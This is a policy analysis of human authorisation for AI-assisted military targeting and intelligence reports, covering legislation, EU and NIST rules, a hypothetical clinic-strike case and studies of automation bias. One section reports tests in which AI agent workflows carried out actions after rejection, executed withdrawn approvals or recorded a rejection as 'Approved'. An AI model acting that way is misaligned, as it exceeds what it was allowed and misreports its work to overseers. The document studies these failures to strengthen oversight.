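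The bill also comes closer than any of the others to requiring a second approval. Systems must require "independent review and analysis" by a designated commander before using force against previously unauthorised targets or materially expanding a set of targets. If every new AI nomination counts as a previously unauthorised target, an analyst would nominate and a commander would review, much as in dual authorisation. But the designated commander is the "highest ranking commissioned officer" with command authority over the system. For software used across CENTCOM, that could mean the admiral in charge, who could not independently review some 350 targets a day. The bill realistically lets one commander answer for a whole class of engagements, but individual targets would then have to be reviewed lower in the chain of command.

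The bill's exceptions remove much of the record-keeping that its record clause appears to require. The design rules exempt systems that are not weapon systems and systems whose sole purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets. In the warehouse case, the detection model would probably be exempt on both grounds, and the language model on the first. The required records might begin only when someone assigned a weapon, after the mistaken identification. A lawyer could argue that the rules do apply, because the bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes cueing targets to operators and ranking them. The outcome would depend on whether Maven counts as part of a weapon.

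The HALO Act would require the Pentagon to review existing systems within 180 days of the law's taking effect and immediately stop using any it could not certify. But the repair plan for each uncertified system would have to include any justification for its "continued use" in the meantime. These requirements conflict, and a department that wanted to keep a system running would rely on the second.

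None of the three proposals requires separation of duties, so one officer with the necessary authority could still both nominate a target and approve the strike. An ordinary intelligence report, such as an assessment that a foreign factory makes missile parts, would fall outside all three sets of logging rules unless it supported a decision about force or the Pentagon designated that use as high-consequence. The bills concern the Department of Defense, so their logging rules would not cover the CIA's own analysis. Combining the scope of S. 4656 with the HALO Act's record clause would cover the warehouse case from the first detection to the strike, but not the published assessment.

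### From the committee texts to the final defence bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill on 4 June 2026, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own bill within days, on an 18–9 vote. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate bill's AI provisions largely follow a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts of another from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The provisions are not based on either the Gillibrand or the Schiff bill.

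The Senate committee's text would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and attach requirements to it. Systems would have to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control, and keep records of target selection data and logic. The Arms Control Association's summary of these requirements does not mention records of the operator's actions. The HALO Act's clause includes those records, and they are its most useful part for telling a careful approval from a reflexive one. The Senate text would also create a repository of failures and near misses. It relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

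Kelly's provision would put the existing directive's standard into statute, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by issuing a new directive, but the department would still have wide discretion over what counts as appropriate. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the provision would effectively override the president's June memorandum by blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. That seems too strong, because the directive already allows autonomous weapons, and the Arms Control Association describes the committee as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of them.

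The House committee released the final version of the defence bill on 8 December 2026 (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Some provisions in that version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), differ from the May text. For example, a section on "budget review and certification" of research spending became one on "budget review and guidance", and a section on test facilities moved from number 213 to 217. The May wording of section 1513 should therefore be treated as a proposal and compared with the final bill, where its successor is best found by subject rather than number. The final bill has no legal force until both chambers pass it and the president signs it. It also contains the year's Intelligence Authorization Act, so rules for intelligence agencies could come from a different part of the bill.

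### Allied policy and international commitments

Britain's main text is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. This internal directive puts into practice the ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022, which require clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and defined means of human control throughout each system's life. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and project teams must assess and document ethical risks. Like the US directive, JSP 936 concentrates on whether a system is fit for use, and it has no general rule requiring two people to approve each output.

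NATO's six principles of responsible use, from its 2021 AI strategy, are a political commitment that each member carries out through its own rules. They include accountability, under which "clear human responsibility shall apply", and a joint principle of explainability and traceability. As in the Pentagon's version, traceability means that people can understand and review an application. An ally could endorse the principle without recording individual targeting decisions. This matters in coalition operations, where one country may act on a target nomination from another country's software and have no right to see how the software produced it.

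At the United Nations, government experts have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2017 under a treaty on conventional weapons. One of their eleven guiding principles of 2019 is that humans should remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. The principles are not binding, and the group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets, so most decision-support software falls outside their main subject.

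The United States and China have also made statements about human control but gave little detail. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. According to China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quoted in a December 2026 column, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

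Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" could describe an officer who studies the evidence for an hour or one who clicks through a list. There is no text, and neither government has told its forces which it means or offered the other a way to check. Checking would be difficult because a targeting log reveals sources and methods that no military would willingly show a rival.

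### Europe's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, goes further than any of these military texts. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a station's cameras with a database of wanted people. The organisation using it may not act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's introductory notes allow one of them to be the person operating the system.

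The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm that the face belongs to the person in the database, but it does not require two people to decide whether to arrest that person. Dual authorisation in targeting covers the decision to act, but it could also require each person to check the identification separately, as the Act does. Separate checks may still rely on the same evidence, for example if both people compare the same blurred image with the same old photograph.

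The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the second verification is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the settings where a false match can do the most harm, and a government could use this exception to remove the check there.

Article 12 connects the check to a log. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lives, and remote biometric systems must record at least four things:

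1. when each use began and ended;
2. which reference database the system searched;
3. the input data that led to a match;
4. the identity of the people who verified the result.

With that list, an investigator could find the two reviewers and see the image that produced the match. The list does not include the reviewers' reasons, how long they looked or what happened to the person afterwards. Providers and users must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is short given that a wrongful detention case may take years to reach court.

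These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this class of system, as part of the Digital Omnibus amendments. There is therefore still little practical experience with the two-person rule.

Armed forces and intelligence services would not have to follow the rule even then. Article 2(3) exempts AI that any organisation, public or private, supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army's face-matching system at a checkpoint abroad therefore falls outside the Act. If a police force later adopts the same software for ordinary law enforcement, the exemption ends. The system then needs the log, and it also needs the second verifier unless the proportionality exception applies.

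## Designing the authorisation step

None of the military rules describes how a second approval should work, so a unit that wants one has to design it. The nearest templates are two of NIST's computer security controls, AC-3(2) on dual authorisation and AC-5 on separation of duties. In AC-3(2), NIST leaves a blank where each organisation lists the actions that need two approvals. A targeting cell could write in "sending a strike order that rests on an AI output", and its software would then block the order until two authorised people had approved it. Under AC-5, organisations must document which duties have to be split between different people and set access rights to match.

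A cell needs both dual authorisation (AC-3(2)) and separation of duties (AC-5). With AC-3(2) alone, two analysts who built a nomination together could supply both approvals. AC-5 would prevent the analyst from authorising the strike, but without AC-3(2) the software might accept an officer's approval of a nomination that no analyst had signed for. Neither control specifies what the second person should review.

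### An example: the warehouse and the clinic

In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs a warehouse at the edge of a town on Monday morning, and a detection model marks two lorries at the loading door as military transport. An analyst asks a language model what the building is for. The model condenses nine reports, the newest from 14 months ago, into "The warehouse stores rocket motors". The analyst nominates the building for a strike early on Wednesday. But a medical charity took over the warehouse six weeks ago and opened a clinic, and the lorries are delivering beds. All nine reports were accurate when written, but the summary wrongly presented their information as current.

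The no-strike list could be missing a clinic that opened six weeks ago, even with frequent reviews. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) called for such reviews and put medical clinics in the most sensitive category of protected facilities, in an instruction on estimating civilian harm that they have since replaced.

### Choosing the authoriser

The authoriser must have the authority to approve the strike, which the joint commander's guidance may delegate. Choosing someone more senior than this requires is not clearly better. A colonel can refuse a nomination more easily than a captain, but probably has less time to look at the images. It matters more that the authoriser is not junior to the originator and is not appraised by the originator's boss.

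AC-3(2) requires only that both people be authorised. A related control on changes to computer systems, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, is stricter. It requires two qualified people with the skills to judge whether a change is correct, and it makes both accountable. That standard suits a strike better. A possible model for the training is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's (2026) five-day course for staff who estimate collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian property. It takes about 40 hours, including 12 of practical exercises and 3.5 of tests. A course for authorisers could include exercises built on AI errors, such as a summary that presents old reporting as current.

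An authoriser from a different reporting line has less reason to want the nomination to succeed, but may know less about the area and be harder to reach. In deliberate targeting, the authoriser can come from another section. In dynamic targeting, a reasonable compromise is someone in the same operations centre who answers to a different supervisor.

An intelligence agency's vetting reply does not count as the second approval. In a targeting doctrine that may differ from this year's revision, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) make vetting optional and say that the replies do not restrict the commander's authority to strike. The replies clarify the risk for the commander, but the agencies do not share it.

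The software also has to tell the two approvers apart. NIST warns that shared accounts reduce accountability. If a terminal stays logged in for a whole shift, one person could give both approvals. Each approver therefore needs a personal account and should log in again to approve. Under AC-5, the staff who manage access rights should not also manage the audit records.

### What the authoriser sees first

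Under the 2018 doctrine, targeteers summarise each target's folder in briefs for decision-makers. If the folder already contains an AI summary, the authoriser may be reading a summary of that summary.

The alternative is to start with the evidence:

1. The authoriser opens the image without the model's boxes, along with the original reports and their dates.
2. The authoriser writes a line on what they show.
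3. The system then reveals the boxes, the AI summary and the originator's case.
4. If the two accounts differ, the authoriser finds out why before deciding.

In the warehouse case, the authoriser, a major, sees two lorries, a queue of people at a side door and no guards, and notes that the newest report is 14 months old. When the summary appears, the major can see that nothing recent supports the word "stores". A major who read the summary first might have taken the lorries as confirmation.

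This order takes longer. When the authoriser has only minutes, the system could mark the object's position but hide its label and confidence score until they have looked at it. The system should still show its recommendation afterwards, because the model may have detected something a person would miss.

The originator also chooses which sources go into the folder, so the authoriser needs to be able to search independently. A reasonable minimum is one search by place and date that the originator did not run. Here, the authoriser would search for anything reported about the warehouse in the past three months.

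### What the authoriser has to state

A click on "approve" shows only that somebody clicked. The 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff contains five basic questions that an authoriser could answer in a line each:

1. Have we positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
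4. How many civilian casualties do we expect?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher command need to decide?

AI outputs call for two more questions. Which original sources did the authoriser open, and what is the date of the newest one that shows the target's present use? Which claims in the AI output could the authoriser not confirm? The major has no good answer to the question about dates, because the nine reports are too old and the image shows lorries but not what is in the building.

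Written answers can become a formality too. A tired officer may paste in yesterday's answers or ask a language model to write new ones. The form should therefore be short, require a link to a specific image or report for each factual answer, and prohibit AI drafting. Even then, a well-written answer does not prove that the authoriser thought about it.

### Handling disagreement

The authoriser needs more options than "approve" and "reject". The most useful is often to return the nomination with a question, as the major does. In response, the analyst requests a drone flight, which shows a red crescent on the roof. The major rejects the nomination, and the analyst proposes the building for the no-strike list. In the careless version of the case, the major reads the summary, sees two boxed lorries and clicks "approve", and an aircraft bombs the clinic on Wednesday.

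An authoriser who corrects a nomination by moving the aimpoint or rewriting the description becomes the originator of that part, so someone else should approve the new version.

A rejection should stand unless a more senior commander reverses it. That commander should read the reasons for the rejection, answer the same written questions and sign as the new authoriser. The originator should not be able to try one officer after another until someone agrees, so a resubmitted nomination must include its earlier rejections. If nobody replies to a referral, the strike does not go ahead.

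Some cases should go to a higher level of review even when both people agree. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose sending ambiguous or high-consequence cases there automatically, though their design is conceptual and they did not test it. The US military already does this for civilian harm. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 doctrine, targets whose expected collateral damage exceeds a set threshold go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

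### Tying the approval to one version

An approval has to identify exactly what the person approved. Suppose the warehouse did hold rocket motors and the major approved the strike on Monday. On Tuesday the analyst reruns the summary on a newer model, moves the aimpoint 40 metres and switches to a heavier bomb. If the approval specifies only "the warehouse", it now covers a strike that the major never reviewed. The 2018 doctrine states that estimates of a weapon's effects apply to particular conditions, and that fairly minor variations in those conditions can change the estimates.

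*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to enforce the link in software that uses language models. The system computes a hash, a short string that almost certainly changes if even one character of a file changes, and stores it with the approval and the evidence that the reviewer saw. Just before the action, a separate program computes the hash again and compares the two. It also checks that the rules in force are the ones the reviewer decided under, that the work went through the required approval, and that any reuse of an earlier decision meets the conditions for reuse. If a check fails, the program blocks the action. Only this program holds the credential needed to act, so an AI agent cannot bypass it.

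For a strike, the approval would have to name at least these things:

| Part of the approval | Warehouse example | What cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Output and evidence | One version of the summary, nine reports, Monday's image | A rerun summary or any new report on the site |
| Target | The warehouse, as a store for rocket motors | Evidence of a different use |
| Place | Two aimpoints on the main hall | A moved aimpoint |
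| Time window | Wednesday, 02:00 to 04:00 | The window closes |
| Conditions | A named bomb, nobody visible outside, no new no-strike entry nearby | Another weapon, people outside or a new entry |

As the first row shows, the hash detects changes to the nomination file but not to the situation it describes. A clinic can open while the nomination stays the same, so the approval also needs a time limit and conditions that someone checks.

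A strict link would cancel the approval whenever someone corrected a spelling mistake. The software could ignore such changes, but Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that overly broad matching can treat different cases as the same and apply an old decision to the wrong one. For strikes, it seems better to accept some unnecessary repeat approvals.

The evidence for this design concerns only its feasibility. The researchers reconstructed approval records from 271,035 traces of code review, translation and writing assistance, but did not compare the design with a working approval system. They also assumed one decision-maker for each approval, so a dual version would need two records from different people, both carrying the same hash.

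### Expiry and withdrawal

Military approvals already have time limits. The joint commander's ranked target list covers a designated period, and the 2018 doctrine lets intelligence agencies raise their concerns again before a strike, especially if considerable time has passed since validation. An approval for a single target needs a time limit based on how quickly the facts about that target could change. A bridge's function won't change within a week, but a building's use can change in a day and a vehicle can drive off in seconds. The approval should lapse as soon as its time window closes, its newest evidence passes a set age or any condition fails.

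Either approver, or any commander above them, should be able to withdraw the approval immediately and without anyone else's agreement. Restoring it should require two people again. This favours caution because nobody can undo a strike, but one called off by mistake can often go ahead later.

A withdrawal of approval also has to reach the people and machines about to act. NIST notes that some systems apply a change in access rights only when the user next opens the file, and tells organisations to find another method if they need the change to take effect immediately. A strike system should therefore check the approval when the order goes out and again at the last practical moment before weapon release, and staff should tell the crew directly if approval is withdrawn.

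### Urgent targets, lost communications and small teams

For time-sensitive targets, the authoriser should already be on shift in the operations centre, with the restrictions and no-strike data on screen. Commanders can approve criteria in advance, such as "any launcher in this valley before dawn", but two people still have to agree that the object in view is a launcher. Under the 2018 doctrine, staff may describe dynamic targets in less detail than planned ones, so the authoriser may have less evidence as well as less time.

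When even this is too slow, NIST's AC-3(10) provides for an "audited override". The organisation decides beforehand who may bypass the control and under what conditions, and the system records each use. NIST's examples include a threat to human life and an event that threatens critical missions, but only the first fits the narrow emergency exception. The wording of AC-3(2) has become less permissive. Under an older version, which the security company Tenable reproduces, organisations did not require two approvals when public safety depended on an immediate response. The current version only directs them to consider the risk.

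If the communications link fails before the second approval arrives, the crew should treat the silence as a refusal. If it fails afterwards, the crew may hold an approval that someone has since withdrawn. Units likely to lose contact should therefore get approvals that expire quickly and have conditions the units can check themselves, such as whether people are outside the building. If an approval depends on a database that the crew can reach only over the link, it should lapse when the link fails.

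Wei and Shu accept that a system that stops whenever a component is unavailable may be safer than one that carries on, but call it brittle if there is no alternative. Here the alternative could be a qualified authoriser who travels with the unit and has delegated authority. Crews defending themselves would still fall under the emergency exception.

A small team may have only two qualified people, who take turns as originator and authoriser. This formally satisfies AC-5, but gives each a reason to be lenient with the other. The rotation that NIST suggests is impossible with one pair. Several teams could share authorisers over a secure link, which would allow rotation but make each team more dependent on communications. If only one qualified person is available and there is no link, the team should hold its AI-assisted nominations unless the emergency exception applies.

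### When software carries out the decision

The authorisation step assumes that the software will act on the two people's decisions. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which carry out several steps by themselves, stop after a rejection and finish the work after an approval. The tests used retail, banking and office tasks, not military systems.

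The researchers first gave three language models 100 retail cases each, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Each case ran once with an approval and once with a rejection. None of the 300 rejected runs produced the forbidden action, but zero in 100 runs per model is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7% for each model. Seven of the 300 approved runs left work unfinished. Some agents asked again for permission they already had, and one confused two addresses.

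Dual authorisation pauses the work until the second person decides, and an approved action may not be carried out afterwards. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, stores a decision while the work is paused and then resumes the work. In 336 of 672 approved runs, it kept the approval on record but failed to carry out the approved action after the pause. It respected all 672 rejections, and a repair to its scheduling code fixed every failure.

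A lost approval can be dangerous when the approved action is a cancellation. Deng and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an officer approves the cancellation of two strikes, but the agent cancels only one and leaves the other active. In a similar test, Google's agent framework received approvals for two order cancellations in one combined reply. It carried out only one of them in all three tasks, with each of the three models. When the approvals arrived separately, it lost none.

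The researchers also tested 59 publicly shared office workflows that had an approval step. Four went ahead after a person chose "Reject". Three never checked the person's answer, and the fourth followed its rejection path but recorded the status as "Approved". All four had passed a check that an approval step was present, so a military buyer should test what happens after a rejection instead of relying on a diagram that shows an approval step.

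The banking tests come closest to the problem of expiry. A person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account, and another payment then used up part of the reserve. In all four approved test cases with each model, the agent made the transfer anyway. When the person withdrew one transfer and approved another, the old transfer still went through in all four, because the framework acted on the stored approval before it read the new message. These results show that recording a condition or a withdrawal does not guarantee that the software will apply it. They do not show how common such failures are in use, because the tests were few and the researchers chose cases likely to expose faults.

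When an agent carries out several steps after one approval, the approval has to make clear which steps it covers. Suppose the major approves "prepare the warehouse strike". An agent could update the target folder, request a drone, choose a bomb and send the order, and claim the same approval for each. The approval should therefore list the permitted steps, and sending the order should always need a separate approval. Any revision to the agent's plan also needs a new approval. *ANASSA* (Papantoniou and Hilton, 2026), a design for AI agents that work with map data, gives each revision of the plan its own version, which an approval could name. Papantoniou and Hilton have not yet tested its performance.

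Agents also pass work to other agents. Tallam (2026), a researcher at an AI company, asks in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* how much authority the second agent inherits, and whether a permission is still valid by the time a long task ends. A cautious answer to the first question is that the second agent may do only what the original approval lists, and must also be told of any refusals.

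Tallam cites a proof that time limits on permissions work badly at machine speed. If an agent takes five actions a second and rechecks its permission once a minute, it could take nearly 300 actions after someone withdraws it. If it must recheck after every three actions, it can take at most three, however fast it works. The agent needs to recheck its permission before every step that could kill someone.

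Official guidance on designing this step is still to come. NIST plans versions of its controls for single AI agents and groups of agents, according to its project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated in October 2026. So far the page offers a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI.

### Releasing an intelligence report

Suppose the analyst puts the warehouse summary into an intelligence report instead of a nomination. The procedure follows the same order, with different choices:

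1. **Authoriser.** A senior analyst who knows the subject and did not work on the draft approves the content. The release officer's decision on sharing it with allies does not count as the second approval.
2. **Evidence.** The authoriser opens the sources for the main judgements before reading the draft, which marks any sentences that AI wrote.
3. **Statement.** For each main judgement, the authoriser names the sources opened, the date of the newest and anything they could not confirm.
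4. **Disagreement.** A report can carry two views, which a strike cannot. If the analysts still disagree after a senior review, the report can print both positions with the reasons.
5. **Version.** The approval covers the exact text, its classification and a list of recipients. Adding a country or rewriting a judgement requires a new approval.
6. **Expiry.** The approval lapses if relevant new reporting arrives before release. If an error emerges after release, the agency sends a correction to every recipient and to the owners of products that cite the report.

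For the fifth step, NIST's AC-3(9) adds two checks before information leaves a system. The receiving system must provide agreed protections, and the sender must confirm that the information is suitable for release. These checks protect secrets but do not test whether the report is true. AI makes the second check harder. Tallam points out that an agent may combine two sources that a reader is allowed to see into a result that the reader is not allowed to see. For example, a list of flight times and a list of photographed sites might together reveal where a secret drone operates. The release officer must therefore judge the finished text as well as the label on each source.

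The authoriser would find the same 14-month gap in the warehouse report that the major found. The sentence "The warehouse stores rocket motors" would become "Reports at least 14 months old describe rocket motors at the warehouse; its present use is unknown". Because readers may open the warehouse report much later, the published version should give the date of the newest source report instead of its age.

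## How well a second reviewer catches machine errors

Dual authorisation assumes that a second person will catch errors that the first missed. The evidence for this is weaker than the number of two-person rules suggests. In the closest laboratory test, pairs missed as many machine errors as people working alone. In hospitals, a second check that relies on the first adds little. None of the studies below tested two officers approving AI target nominations, so they apply only in part.

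### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, such as nominating a lorry as a target because a detection model labelled it a launcher. An omission error is overlooking something because the machine did not flag it, such as a queue of patients in a part of the image where the model drew no box.

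The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, or rejecting sound advice because it comes from a machine. Both tendencies have contributed to fatal mistakes. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, partly because an automated aid misidentified the aircraft and crews habitually relied on the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes set aside correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard.

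Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, measured both kinds of error for NASA. In one experiment in the report *Automation*, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer that announced events and recommended responses. The computer failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the computer missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The computer also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew their gauges were always right and the computer could be wrong.

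Even so, the students with the computer did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An imperfect aid can therefore be worth having even when it causes errors that its users would not have made alone. A second reviewer is supposed to catch those errors.

### Two people watching one machine

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether a second person helps. Skitka's NASA report gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. In that experiment, 144 students did the same flight task, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The computer again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the display, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons.

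Having a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%, and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people with a 31% miss rate had watched independently, both would have missed only about 0.6 of the six events. An experiment of this size would probably have detected an improvement that large, but possibly not a small one.

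One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when someone else shares the task. The co-pilots were also busy with 75 multiplication problems, which the researchers gave them to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Both people were also looking at the same screen, and the same computer directed their attention.

An authoriser reviews the nomination after the originator has finished and has to make a separate decision, so it is harder for the authoriser to leave the work to someone else than it was for these co-pilots. The experiment more closely resembles an operations centre where the second officer glances at a shared screen while answering radio calls. Its participants were students, but a parallel simulator study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews. That study had no solo pilots for comparison, so it does not show whether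 the second pilot helped.

### Military judgements with AI advice

The largest experiment on a military task dates from 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, right or wrong, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

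Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the people who knew least about the technology had an estimated 20% chance of switching. The chance peaked at 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% for those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make a reviewer more trusting instead of more careful.

Switching can be reasonable. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. People who got every practice round right switched less often after AI advice (18%) than people who got none right (over 25%). This suggests that authorisers should be people who can do the identification themselves.

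Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later ran the same test on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, surveyed in May 2025, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

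The result is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and were already better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the comparison group. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could not randomly assign people to West Point, and the two surveys were three years apart.

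Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure may overstate their distrust of AI, because the number of trials suggests that the count includes people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and so had no reason to switch.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when it described the adviser as still in testing. This matters more for pairs of reviewers than the previous finding does. Paying attention to test results is sensible, but an overly generous description from a supplier will mislead the originator and the authoriser in the same direction.

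An authoriser's miss rate could easily be higher than 8.3%. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst often first sees an image with the model's boxes already on it. The advice was also only a label, "friendly" or "enemy". A language model gives reasons in fluent prose, which could make a wrong answer more persuasive or give a careful reader more to check. The experiment also did not measure omission errors or include a second reviewer.

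### Second checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them, so medicine is the best source of evidence on routine double-checking. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The observers distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the first nurse passes on information that may influence the second, for example by asking "This is 5 milligrams, isn't it?"

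The nurses nearly always did the double-checks that the rules required, but rarely did them independently. These non-independent, or "primed", checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. When nurses double-checked without being required to, errors were less likely and less serious, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2020), a British charity. People may check more carefully when they choose to, or the nurses who volunteered may have been more careful in the first place.

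Other hospital evidence is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. Of those three, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link and one measured only whether staff followed the rule. The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices responded in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that the lack of good studies was no reason to give up independent checks, provided that hospitals use them selectively. An audit of public and private hospitals, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, found lower odds of harm where two people had checked. But it examined errors that had already happened, so it cannot show how many errors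 a second check prevented.

Staff may also skip most of the procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted mistakes, only 55% of participants noticed a documented allergy, and 55% noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form. The median participant completed one of the seven items in the double-check.

Checking a medicine is easier than checking a target because a nurse can compare the label with a prescription, whereas a target reviewer has no equivalent document stating what is inside a warehouse. As in medicine, people under time pressure will probably provide both required signatures whether or not the second person has checked anything.

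Breast screening is closer to image analysis. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women that compared this practice with a system in which AI scored each scan, with most scans then going to one radiologist and the highest-risk ones to two. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, while two radiologists without AI found 73.8%. False alarms did not increase, and interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

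The trial is good evidence against assuming that two people always do better than one person with a machine. It also suggests that reviewers' time is more useful when spent on the cases that need it most. But the headline figures concern missed cancers, which are comparable to missed enemy launchers in targeting. A wrongful strike is comparable to a false alarm, where the AI group only matched the two radiologists.

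Errors in cancer screening and targeting also have different consequences. A woman who gets a false alarm has more tests, which usually correct the mistake, but no later test can correct a mistaken strike. Doctors also learn which scans they misread when a cancer appears later, so developers can check whether the AI's risk scores are accurate. A military may never find out who was in a building it destroyed. An enemy may well also try to disguise military targets as civilian ones to fool a particular model, a problem that cancer screening doesn't have.

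For these reasons, the trial does not justify dropping the second approval for strikes that the software rates as safe. A cell could still vary the effort by keeping two approvals for every strike but spending longer on nominations with old reporting, a single source or civilians nearby.

### What is known about Lavender

The best-known account of hurried review in war is +972 Magazine's April 2024 report on Israel's Lavender system. The report's two most quoted numbers have narrower origins than many retellings suggest.

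The figure of 20 seconds per target comes from one of the six officers interviewed, who was describing their own usual practice, according to the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024). The officers say the 10% error rate comes from the army's own check. In their account, relayed by the Israeli news site Ynet, an intelligence unit judged 90% of a random sample of Lavender's results accurate, and the army then approved wide use of the system. The 10% therefore describes errors in the list before review, not the share of strikes that killed the wrong person. It also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant, because Lavender reportedly sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group.

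The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) rejects this account. Besides calling Lavender a database, it denied in its full reply to the Guardian that it uses any AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The IDF cited its rules while the officers described what they did, so their accounts of how carefully people checked may differ partly because practice departed from the rules. However, they directly contradict each other on whether Lavender makes predictions.

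A later Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, drew on interviews with more than a dozen people, three of whom confirmed that Lavender scored individuals. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel, a related system, took between three minutes and five hours. But one person said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, and a soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

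Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They cite the Post's investigation, but it supports them less than they imply because it describes skipped checks as well as long ones. Review most likely varied greatly between units and over time. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems.

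According to two people cited by the Post, the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. This change matters more for dual authorisation than the 20 seconds in the same account. Senior commanders also received reports that did not say whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. An officer giving a second approval on such a report could not have known which findings needed an independent check.

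### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose that a hypothetical unit reviews 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong, and that each reviewer misses 30% of the wrong ones. One reviewer lets 30 errors through. If a second reviewer then misses 30% of those, 9 remain.

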